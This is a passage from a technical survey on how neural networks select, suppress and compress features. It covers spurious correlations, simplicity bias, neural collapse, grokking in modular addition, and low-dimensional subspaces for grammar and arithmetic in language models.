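These networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognize birds there, in which case the experiment shows only that training on Waterbirds did not erase that ability. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on "Dominoes" images, which stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a harder picture of another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. The lower picture determined the label, and the upper digit was a spurious cue. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier could identify the lower picture from the frozen activations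 almost as accurately as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A linear classifier could still identify the lower picture with high accuracy when it was a digit or clothing, but not when it was a car or truck.

The repair requires balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the training set and of the held-out set used for retraining. They found substantial gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, whereas earlier work had found that retraining helped even when both had the same imbalance. The frozen network supplies the bird feature, but only the new data can provide evidence that the background is misleading. Balancing the known groups may still not be enough.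 In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), changing the mix of species within the minority group notably lowered the worst-group accuracy of most methods tested on Waterbirds.

### Unused features that remain decodable

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured what happens to features that a network doesn't need. They drew images that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained two kinds of convolutional network to classify one of these features while the other two varied independently. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict each feature from the network's activations. Chance accuracy was 14.3% because each task used seven classes.

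Decoding results need to be compared with those from an untrained network, because untrained networks already pass on a good deal of information. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, a decoder could recover colour perfectly, and shape and texture above chance. Training made the target feature easier to decode and the other two harder, though they stayed above chance. This agrees with the partial suppression of irrelevant inputs in the stripe model.

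When two features both predicted the label perfectly, networks did not represent them equally well. Colour was easier to decode than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to decode than texture, which is the same order as in untrained networks. In some layers, training made the less decodable feature even harder to decode.

Hermann and Lampinen then tested whether networks would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable but difficult one. Each input was a list of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 bits. The difficult feature, in the other 16, required an exclusive-or computation, in which no single bit is informative by itself. The difficult feature always matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks already relied more on the easy feature when it matched only 80% of the time. The difficult feature was reliably decodable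 only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. So features do not always survive training the way the bird feature did in Waterbirds.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme this bias can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built data in which every coordinate predicts the label perfectly. One threshold on the first coordinate separates the labels, but each of the other coordinates requires four, because the labels alternate along it in five bands, or "slabs".

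Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a network used by replacing a coordinate's values with values from randomly chosen examples, which breaks its link to the label. They then scored how well the outputs still separated the two labels, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One test had 249 slab coordinates and one simple coordinate. Randomizing all 249 slab coordinates left the score at 1.0, while randomizing only the simple one reduced it to 0.5. The networks learned the slabs perfectly when the simple coordinate was absent.

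In a three-slab version, points with one label have a slab coordinate of 0, and points with the other have −1 or +1. The positive and negative products of this coordinate with the label cancel, so their average is zero, as it is for an irrelevant input, which helps to explain this result. Training changes a neuron's weight on the slab coordinate only if the neuron responds to just part of the data, and even then the change is small. For a two-layer network on such data, Shah and colleagues prove that the weights on the simple coordinate become larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor that grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of inputs.

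Image classifiers behaved the same way. Each picture in one dataset showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, and randomizing the vehicles didn't change their predictions, although one of these architectures could reach 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. This doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, who used a decoder on a similar dataset, because a decoder tests whether the activations contain a feature, while randomizing the feature tests whether the output depends on it.

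Simplicity bias can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple coordinate and several seven-slab coordinates. The simple coordinate was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the slab coordinates allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple coordinate. They scored 98% or more on the training data but about 95% on test data, so they had memorized many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the slabs. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) similarly reports that, on images in which texture matters, networks often rely on a few coarse patterns even though fine detail predicts the label better.

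Predicting which feature a network will rely on is hard without a definition of "simple", and researchers use several. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (its correlation with the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Proposed measures of availability include low frequency, decodability before training and a short description.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives another definition of simplicity bias, based on dimension. A network is simplicity-biased if its output depends only on a small subspace of the input, even though the other directions contain enough information to classify accurately. In the paper's test, the part of one example inside the subspace is combined with the part of another outside it, and the output should match that of the first example. Networks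 with one hidden layer trained on Waterbirds met this definition. The subspace is small because these networks left useful directions unused, and a second network could learn the task from those directions.

The bias depends on how the network is trained. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same images of digits and vehicles. By treating the top-ranked directions as the most important features, it found networks that did use the vehicles.

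### How exceptions bring in the true feature

In the Dominoes experiments, the hardest lower pictures became readable once 1% of the training images broke the correlation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a theory of why such exceptions matter. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The product of the first two entries determines the label, and neither entry is informative alone. A third entry, the shortcut, equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples.

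A two-layer network provably learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 0% on them and 100% on the rest, even with enough data to learn the true feature if the shortcut were absent. This happens because the loss gives little weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Once the shortcut fits the majority, those examples barely affect the weights, and the network's representation of the true feature stops growing.

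With more exceptions, the balance changes. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealized single neuron on which the ordinary examples push the shortcut up and the exceptions push it down. These pushes cancel when the shortcut's contribution to the output reaches

γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

Both groups still strengthen the true feature, however, and it grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ. This rate falls from 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions to 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the true feature overtook the shortcut after about 500 steps. The shortcut never disappeared, and some neurons then carried it while others carried the true feature. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes the same mechanism, in which exceptions dominate the gradient once the shortcut is saturated.

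LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that the network receives fresh examples at every training step, so it cannot memorize the exceptions. This limits how far their result applies to Waterbirds, where a large network sees the same 56 waterbirds on land repeatedly. It can fit those images individually, after which training on them no longer moves it towards a general rule.

The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest total description of a rule plus the labels it fails to predict. With a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, describing the labels takes about 0.29 bits per example. If a perfect rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut, it gives a shorter total after about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut is never wrong,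 the perfect rule never gives a shorter total. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the paper's networks switched features in the predicted order. The theory also predicts that more data can do harm by favoring a complicated but unreliable cue. However, it describes an ideal compressor, and Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on the 95% cue even with enough data to learn the better ones.

### Neural collapse

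Late in training, many classifiers take on a simple geometry, but this does not necessarily mean that the background no longer influences them. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image datasets and continued well after the networks had fitted almost all the training labels. The activations feeding the last layer clustered more and more tightly around the mean for their class. These class means moved towards equal distances from their common centre and equal angles to one another. The last layer's weights lined up with the class means, so in effect the network chose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

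For C classes, the class means span C − 1 dimensions. They add up to zero when measured from their common centre, so any one of them is determined by the others. Two classes give two opposite points on a line, and three give an equilateral triangle in a plane. With ten classes, activations in a layer of several hundred units end up close to ten points in a nine-dimensional subspace.

Collapse removes the variation among training images with the same label, but it does not show which input feature determines where an image is sent. For example, if every waterbird in a version of Waterbirds appears on water and every landbird on land, one network could respond only to the bird and another only to the background. Both could send all training waterbirds to one point and all training landbirds to the opposite point, so their collapse would be identical and perfect. Only the first would correctly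 classify a new picture of a gull in a forest. Adding exceptions to the training set doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the second network could memorize them and send each to the correct point.

Neural collapse on training images does not imply collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse did not occur on test data, and that in several settings networks with more collapse in training performed worse on test data. Papyan and colleagues, by contrast, had seen test accuracy and robustness improve as collapse progressed.

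Collapse may not occur in the experiments on backgrounds. Hill and colleagues, who expected collapse to explain why last-layer retraining works, measured the ratio of within-class to between-class variation on Waterbirds and three other benchmarks. The ratio fell in the first few passes through the data and then levelled off without approaching zero, even after more than three times the usual training. This is compatible with the theoretical result in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), which concerns the best possible solution to the training problem. Ordinary training can stop far short of that solution.

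### What training selects for

The training loss does not distinguish between a variable that determines the label and one that merely accompanies it. A feature's influence depends on how well it predicts the training labels and how easily the network can extract it, so ordinary training is not generally guaranteed to discard spurious variables. When the spurious variable is easier to extract than the true one, training may suppress the true one instead, especially if the two predict different labels in few or no training examples.

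Compression can preserve every decision a network makes and still remove what someone would need to correct it. A classifier with two labels decides by comparing two weighted sums of the activations that feed its last layer, so its decision depends on a single direction among those activations. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them, and an engineer could keep only that direction and reproduce every decision exactly. In the Waterbirds network, however, that direction mixes bird and background. Last-layer retraining works by choosing a different direction, which the compressed network would no longer have.

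## Small networks that learn modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p, written (a + b) mod p. On a clock face, for example, p is 12 and 9 + 5 gives 2. There are only p² possible inputs, and researchers have worked out how some trained networks compute the output. They can therefore compare the directions a network uses with the directions the calculation requires. It is hard to say how many directions an image classifier needs to recognize a bird, because nobody can list every feature it might use.

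The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It is trained on a random part of the addition table, often 30%, and tested on the remaining pairs.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. In one run, on division mod 97, the network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other examples stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after about a million steps. The researchers called this late generalization grokking.

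The delay grows as the training set shrinks. On a harder table, with 25–30% of the entries available for training, removing one percentage point of the entries lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other changes to training.

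Because memorization and generalization happen at different times, grokking lets researchers check which of the two goes with a fall in dimension.

### Adding numbers by rotating them

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned for p = 113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)). It does this for a few whole-number frequencies k. With k = 1 the numbers go round the circle once in order, and with k = 2 they go round twice.
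2. The attention and neuron layers combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for the sine.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the chosen frequencies.

Every term in the score equals 1 at the right answer, because subtracting p from a + b changes each angle by whole turns of the circle. For example, when p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the right answer is 2, and the candidates score as follows.

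| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but the right answer then scores only 0.38 higher than the best wrong one. This margin rises to 1.6 with two frequencies and 3.5 with all three, because different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers.

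With a larger p, a single frequency leaves almost no margin (about 0.0015 for p = 113). In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that on the order of log p random frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin. By their formula, six random frequencies for p = 113 give a margin of at least 0.6 with a probability of at least 90%.

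The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Each has a cosine and a sine, which makes ten directions, and the matrix that turns the network's 512 neuron outputs into scores was almost exactly rank ten. Keeping only those ten directions of the neuron outputs halved the loss, so they are sufficient in this layer. They are also necessary, because removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly.

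The number of frequencies depends on the order in which the numbers are listed. Networks trained on multiplication mod p had seemed to need nearly all frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was because the numbers were listed in the order that suits addition. When p is prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Mod 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 5, which is 3⁵. When the numbers are listed by exponent, the network again uses only a few frequencies. Reordering the rows of a matrix does not change its rank, so this problem affects counts of frequencies but not counts based on singular values.

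### When the directions disappear

Nanda and colleagues tracked the circular algorithm during training by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and then with only those frequencies removed. The network memorized for about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circular algorithm, but test accuracy was still low. Test loss fell suddenly only in a third phase, "cleanup", when weight decay removed what the network had memorized. Without weight decay or some other regularization, their networks did not grok.

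This suggested that a preference for small or simple solutions causes grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the delay to competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. Several groups had also seen the effective rank of the weights fall as test accuracy rose, so low rank itself was a possible cause.

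Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested this on addition mod 97. They trained 30 one-layer transformers for 25,000 steps with the same weight decay, and 29 of them grokked. All of them fitted the training data within 250 steps. They define the onset of grokking as the first step with 95% test accuracy, and it ranged from step 6,500 to 21,000. If memorization triggered compression, compression should come at about the same step in every run.

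The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the neurons fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset was early or late (the correlation was 0.99). This excludes a fall before step 4,000 that occurs in all runs because weight decay shrinks the random starting weights. From step 4,000 to the end, the effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked, but by only 15–23% in seven that memorized without grokking, six of which were trained with weaker weight decay.

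The fall begins about 1,900 steps before the onset on average, but in 28 of the 29 runs test accuracy had already reached 10% when the fall began. Compression in the transformer therefore starts while the network is learning to generalize and mostly happens afterward.

Mehendale and Chopra also counted directions by their effect on the network's outputs. They replaced one weight matrix at a time with its best rank-k approximation and found the smallest k that changed the outputs by at most 10%. Three thousand steps before the onset, k ranged from 27 to 53 across the matrices. By the end of training, it ranged from 8 to 13. The embedding mostly used about four frequencies, which accounts for eight directions. For three of the four matrices, k had fallen halfway to its final value 740 to 960 steps before the onset, at about the time the network was losing its memorized solution.

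Replacing the matrix that feeds the neurons with two thin matrices of rank 13 would reduce the numbers stored from 65,536 to 8,320. But each count is for compressing one matrix while leaving the others unchanged, so it does not show that all of them can be compressed together.

### Keeping the answers or keeping the outputs

Mehendale and Chopra's second network, which gave a different result, was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 128 units that squared their inputs instead of applying ReLU. It had no embedding and was trained to output exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. They truncated its first-layer matrix and counted how many directions were needed to keep 99% of test accuracy, and how many to keep the outputs within 10%.

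| Training step | Test accuracy | Directions to keep accuracy | Directions to keep outputs | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 119 | 122 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 65 | 122 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 89 | 127 | 0.61 |

The network appears to condense soon after generalizing, when the number of directions needed to preserve its accuracy falls from 119 to 65. However, the number needed to preserve its outputs does not fall. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so as the margin over the other outputs grows, truncation can distort the outputs more before any answer changes. An untrained network needed 116 directions to preserve its outputs, fewer than the trained one.

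The training target explains part of this. An output of 1 for one answer and 0 for the other 96 contains all 48 frequencies in equal amounts, and leaving out any one of them changes the outputs by √(2/97), or 14%. The transformer was trained with cross-entropy, a loss that rewards a high score for the right answer without fixing the exact outputs. Perceptrons trained with cross-entropy narrowed to 70–81 directions, but only long after the onset.

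Mehendale and Chopra attribute the remaining difference to the architecture. The transformer's embedding confines the numbers to a few directions before they reach the neurons, while the perceptron's first layer receives each number directly and spreads its weights over most frequencies. This explanation fits the finding by McCracken and colleagues that perceptrons with one hidden layer and no embedding learned every available frequency, while those with an embedding or a second hidden layer learned only a few.

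For storage, it may be enough to keep the rank that preserves accuracy, but that rank changes with further training. The perceptron's first-layer matrix is 128 by 194, so factoring it into two smaller matrices saves space only below rank 78. Test accuracy is 100% at both step 20,000 and step 100,000, but the required rank rises from 65 to 89. The factored form saves about 16% at the earlier step and takes more space than the original matrix at the later one.

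The perceptron's effective rank also fell, from 116 to 104, almost entirely after the onset. The largest singular value roughly doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while the 63 weakest kept nearly the same size, so the weak directions did not disappear. Changing one small constant in the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, prevented the fall without reducing accuracy. A falling effective rank is therefore weak evidence that a network has discarded anything.

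### Forcing the rank to be low

If low rank caused grokking, imposing it from the start should make grokking happen sooner. Mehendale and Chopra limited a matrix W to rank r by writing it as a product AB whose inner dimension is r. This changes how the matrix trains even when r is large enough to impose no limit, so low-rank products should be compared with an unrestricted product. They trained five transformers for each setting.

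| Matrix | Rank limit | Runs that grokked | Mean onset in those runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | None | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Neuron input | None | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Neuron input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Neuron input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Neuron input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
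| Neuron input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

Limiting the rank of the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, although the finished solution needs only about eight of the embedding's directions. Limiting the rank of the neuron input matrix left the onset of grokking unchanged at rank 32 and made grokking less reliable at lower ranks. In the few settings where the average onset was earlier, the average leaves out the runs that failed, so it is not evidence of a speed-up. Each setting had only five runs, and rank 32 did worse than rank 24, which suggests that the details are noisy.

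Writing the perceptron's first layer as a product with no rank limit moved the onset of grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. With a rank limit of 64, the onset came at step 2,450. Compared only with the ordinary network, low rank would seem to make grokking five times faster, but the rank limit delayed it relative to the unrestricted product.

The order of events is easier to explain if compression is a result of grokking. Memorizing thousands of unrelated pairs takes many directions, and removing those directions while the network still depends on them to fit the training data would raise the loss. Once the circular algorithm, a general solution that uses few directions, fits all the data, the memorized part no longer helps, so weight decay can shrink it and the rank falls.

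These experiments show that low rank alone is not enough to trigger generalization in these networks. Weight decay could still be a common cause of generalization and compression in the transformer, but it cannot be the cause in every network, because the perceptron grokked at the same step without it.

### How weight decay adds redundant frequencies

With much longer training, weight decay can also increase the dimension. Schiffman trained two-layer transformers on addition mod 53. They grokked after about 800 passes through the data, and training continued to 20,000. At grokking, the subspace that passed both removal tests had about 15 dimensions. By the end it had about 50, and the networks used close to 26 frequencies, the maximum for this modulus. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after grokking, the subspace stayed small.

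The necessary subspace grew because the network now computed the same answer in many equivalent ways, while the sufficient subspace hardly grew. This is compatible with the narrowing that Mehendale and Chopra measured, since they counted sufficient directions and followed their transformers for a shorter time after grokking.

A penalty on weights adds frequencies because it applies to the sum of the squared weights. Producing an effect of size 10 with one weight gives a penalty of 100, while ten weights of size 1 produce the same effect with a penalty of only 10.

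In the example with p = 7, suppose the network must have a margin of 1. A single frequency at strength 1 gives a margin of 0.38, so its strength must be 2.66, and the square of that is 7.1. With all three frequencies at equal strength, each strength must be only 0.29, and the squares add up to 0.24. The redundant solution's sum of squares is therefore about 29 times smaller.

Schiffman's general argument considers the gap between the right answer and the one next to it. A frequency k with strength αₖ contributes αₖψₖ to this gap, where ψₖ = 1 − cos(2πk/p). The network must keep the sum of these contributions at or above some δ while minimizing the sum of the αₖ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

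(Σ αₖψₖ)² ≤ (Σ αₖ²)(Σ ψₖ²)

The two sides are equal only when the strengths αₖ are proportional to the ψₖ. Every ψₖ is positive, so the minimizing solution uses every frequency. The minimum is δ²/Σψₖ², which equals 4δ²/(3p) for odd p.

The argument depends on each frequency having its own nearly separate set of weights, so that the squared weights add up to about Σαₖ². If each strength is instead the product of one weight in each of two layers, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is proportional to the strength rather than its square. Spreading the strength over several frequencies then helps less, but in the example it still reduces the sum about threefold.

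Schiffman uses the same idea to predict the length of the delay. After memorization, weight decay increases the margin through all the frequencies at once, so grokking should come sooner with stronger weight decay and with a larger p. The measured delay was almost inversely proportional to weight decay. It also shrank as p grew, and networks with p of 17 or less had not grokked after 50,000 steps. A larger p also means a larger table and usually more training pairs, which may explain part of that trend.

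The best time to study or simplify such a network may therefore be just after it generalizes. Schiffman suggests reducing weight decay towards zero at that point.

### Training inside a subspace chosen in advance

When only the rank is limited, the network must still learn which few directions to use. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, instead computed suitable directions before training and confined the network to them. For modular addition, their construction gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency. The frequency must share no factor with the modulus p, or different numbers will map to the same point. On a 12-hour clock, for example, a frequency of 2 maps 1 and 7 to the same point, and a network given only those points can be right at most half the time.

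The main experiments used a harder table, in which the network had to predict the result of combining two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. The table's symmetry gives a 16-dimensional target subspace of the 120-dimensional input space. Ordinary training took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. When confined to the target subspace, the network took 150 steps and generalized before it had fully fitted its training data.

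Reducing the dimension helped only in the right subspace, and other subspaces of the same size did much worse. In a random 16-dimensional subspace, the network could not even fit the training set. In the 16 strongest directions of an already trained network, test accuracy stalled at 97%. When the embeddings' directions were learned with a rank limit of up to 48, the networks grokked less often than with no limit, much as in Mehendale and Chopra's experiments.

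Jeong and colleagues also rotated the embeddings towards the target subspace at step 5,000 of ordinary training, and grokking came 2.4 times sooner. An equally large rotation towards a random subspace made it come only 1.1 times sooner. This supports their view that the delay before grokking is the time training takes to find the right directions, at least on tables of this kind.

Networks trained in the ordinary way generalized without first confining their embeddings to the target subspace. Typically, about 55% of the embeddings' squared norm lay in that subspace when test accuracy reached 95%, rising to about 90% by the end of training. In eight of the twenty runs, the share never exceeded 57%, yet the network still reached full accuracy. As in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, much of the narrowing happened after the network had learned the task.

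Computing the target subspace requires the complete table, including the answers the network is supposed to learn. Jeong and colleagues therefore use the subspace to study the delay, not to speed up training. The target subspace is not defined for tasks without this kind of algebraic structure.

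## Grammar, counting and arithmetic inside large language models

English grammar has no complete table of answers, so researchers cannot compute the right subspace in advance. They have to start from a language model's activations and outputs to find the directions it uses for a task.

### Algorithmic Core Extraction

Schiffman ranks directions with a method called Algorithmic Core Extraction, which has four steps:

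1. Run the model on many inputs and record the activations of one layer. Subtract their average and stack the results as the rows of a matrix H.
2. For each input, compute the gradients of the outputs that matter for the task with respect to the activation. They show how much each output would change if the activation moved slightly in any direction. Stack them as the rows of a matrix J.
3. Take the SVD of the product HJᵀ and convert its r strongest components back into directions in the layer.
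4. Apply the two removal tests to the subspace that these directions span.

Each entry of HJᵀ is the dot product of one input's deviation from the average activation and the gradient at another input. It estimates how much the second input's output would change if we added that deviation to its activation. A direction therefore ranks high only if the activations vary along it and the output responds to changes along it.

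Suppose three units vary independently and each feeds its own output. Unit A's activation has a standard deviation of 10, and the gradient of its output with respect to that activation is 0.1. The two values are 1 and 5 for unit B, and 0.02 and 100 for unit C. A ranks first by variance and C ranks first by gradient. The extraction multiplies the two values, which gives 1, 5 and 2, so B ranks first.

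The idea comes from control theory, where engineers simplify a linear system by dropping internal states that the inputs barely affect or that barely affect the outputs. Linear systems are guaranteed to have a smallest equivalent system, but transformers are not linear and have no such guarantee. Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes, so the method depends on the removal tests.

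### The same contents in different directions

Three of 64 dimensions passed both tests on the four-state sequences, in which each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next symbol in a fixed cycle. The best prediction depends only on the current symbol, so the network has to distinguish four cases. Four points span at most three dimensions when measured from their average, as with the class means in neural collapse.

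Schiffman trained three networks from different random starting weights. Their final weights had almost nothing in common, and their three-dimensional subspaces were nearly at right angles to one another, as you would expect by chance. The subspaces overlapped by about 3%, and two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by 3/64, or about 5%, on average.

Schiffman compared the contents of two subspaces using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the pair of directions, one in each subspace, whose coordinates correlate most strongly over the same inputs, then a second pair and a third. The three correlations averaged about 0.98. The first two are weak evidence, because random subspaces reached 0.89 and 0.65 in a larger test with twelve networks. In that test, the third correlation was 0.95 for the extracted subspaces, but 0.16 for random ones and 0.45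 in untrained networks.

Schiffman also recovered the rule behind the data from the subspaces by fitting a matrix that predicts each point in the subspace from the previous one. The matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how the pattern rotates and fades from step to step, were within 0.02 of those of the process that generated the sequences. This rule is the same in all the networks, although a list of directions found in one would be useless for another.

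### One axis for singular and plural

Schiffman then applied the method to six language models, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. The first task was subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", a model should score "is" above "are", although the nearest noun is plural. The output was the model's scores for "are" and "were" minus its scores for "is" and "was". Performance was the probability that a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher output than one with a singular subject, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

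In the late layers of every model, one direction dominated the others. Keeping only that direction gave a performance of at least 0.91. Removing it gave 0.25 or less, and reversing the activation along it gave 0.10 or less. In the example with the key, reversal cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman also reversed the activation along this direction while the models were generating text freely, and GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal". Errors also appeared with "has" and "have", which were not used to find the direction.

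The axis passes both removal tests, but removing it does not erase the information about grammatical number. A performance of 0.25 is below chance, so the model still distinguishes singular from plural prompts but tends to pick the wrong verb. Some of the information must remain in the other directions or at other positions in the text.

There are also reasons to expect a single axis. Choosing between two options requires only one comparison of scores, as in the image classifier with two labels, and the axis appears near the end of the network. Schiffman points out that the nonlinear layers after it could have required several directions. But subtracting the average activation for singular prompts from the average for plural ones gives nearly the same axis. The harder part of the task is working out which noun is the subject, and the axis holds only the result.

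This result is fairly consistent across models. The prompts' coordinates along one model's axis correlated with their coordinates along another's at 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

A direction that controls grammatical number may also affect other behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that steered for a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered for one task but together steered for an unrelated one. Hewitt optimized these vectors to have these effects, so they may not be typical of directions that form in ordinary training. Still, testing a direction at one strength does not show what it does at others.

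### Two linked subspaces for a task with several steps

The second task was indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads, the parts of its attention layers that operate separately.

At the last word of the prompt, Schiffman found a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions, depending on the model. This subspace was sufficient for the task, and reversing it made the models choose the wrong name. But it was not necessary. Performance stayed between 0.80 and 1 after its removal, so the models could evidently get the answer in another way.

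Schiffman therefore extracted subspaces at two places, the repeated name in an earlier layer and the last word in a later one. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the repeated name, to help separate the task from the rest of the sentence. The smallest pair of subspaces that preserved the answer, and inverted it when reversed, had 6 to 51 dimensions in total. The smallest pair that did this and whose removal also brought performance close to chance had 16 to 143. On new sentences and names, keeping only the larger pair gave performance above 0.99, and removing it reduced performance to between 0.53 and 0.69. As in modular addition, more dimensions had to be removed to disable the behaviour than were needed to perform it.

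One axis at the repeated name was enough to predict which name the model would choose, but moving the activation along that axis did not reliably change the choice. Reversing the answer in all six models required a shift along the difference between the two names as well as along that axis.

The relation between the two subspaces is roughly linear. Schiffman used ordinary runs only to fit a matrix that predicts the state at the last word from the state at the repeated name. When Schiffman replaced the state at the repeated name with the one from the paired prompt, the matrix predicted 61–87% of the change at the last word. A model's own matrix predicted 77% of the change on average, while a matrix from a different model predicted 60% after the two models' activations were aligned. The matrix describes this one behaviour in a form much smaller than the model, though with a sizeable error.

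### Numbers on a helix

Language models represent some variables along curves instead of straight axes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 3.1 98.0%.

The models represent a number by its position along a line and around four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point on the circle with period 10, so this circle gives the last digit. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the combination with all four circles a helix. Their formula has nine terms, the number itself plus a cosine and a sine for each circle. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the helix fills at most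 eight dimensions.

The models appear to add by rotation, much like the small networks trained on modular addition. On the circle with period 10, 37 is 0.7 of a turn from zero and 25 is 0.5. Their sum is 1.2 turns, which ends at the point for 62. Because every period divides 100, 62 and 162 are at the same point on all four circles, and only their positions on the line differ.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, ran the models on it, and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the original activation. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. For comparison, they also inserted the full original activation and a version that kept only its nine directions of greatest variance.

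| Task | Complete activation | Nine directions of greatest variance | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
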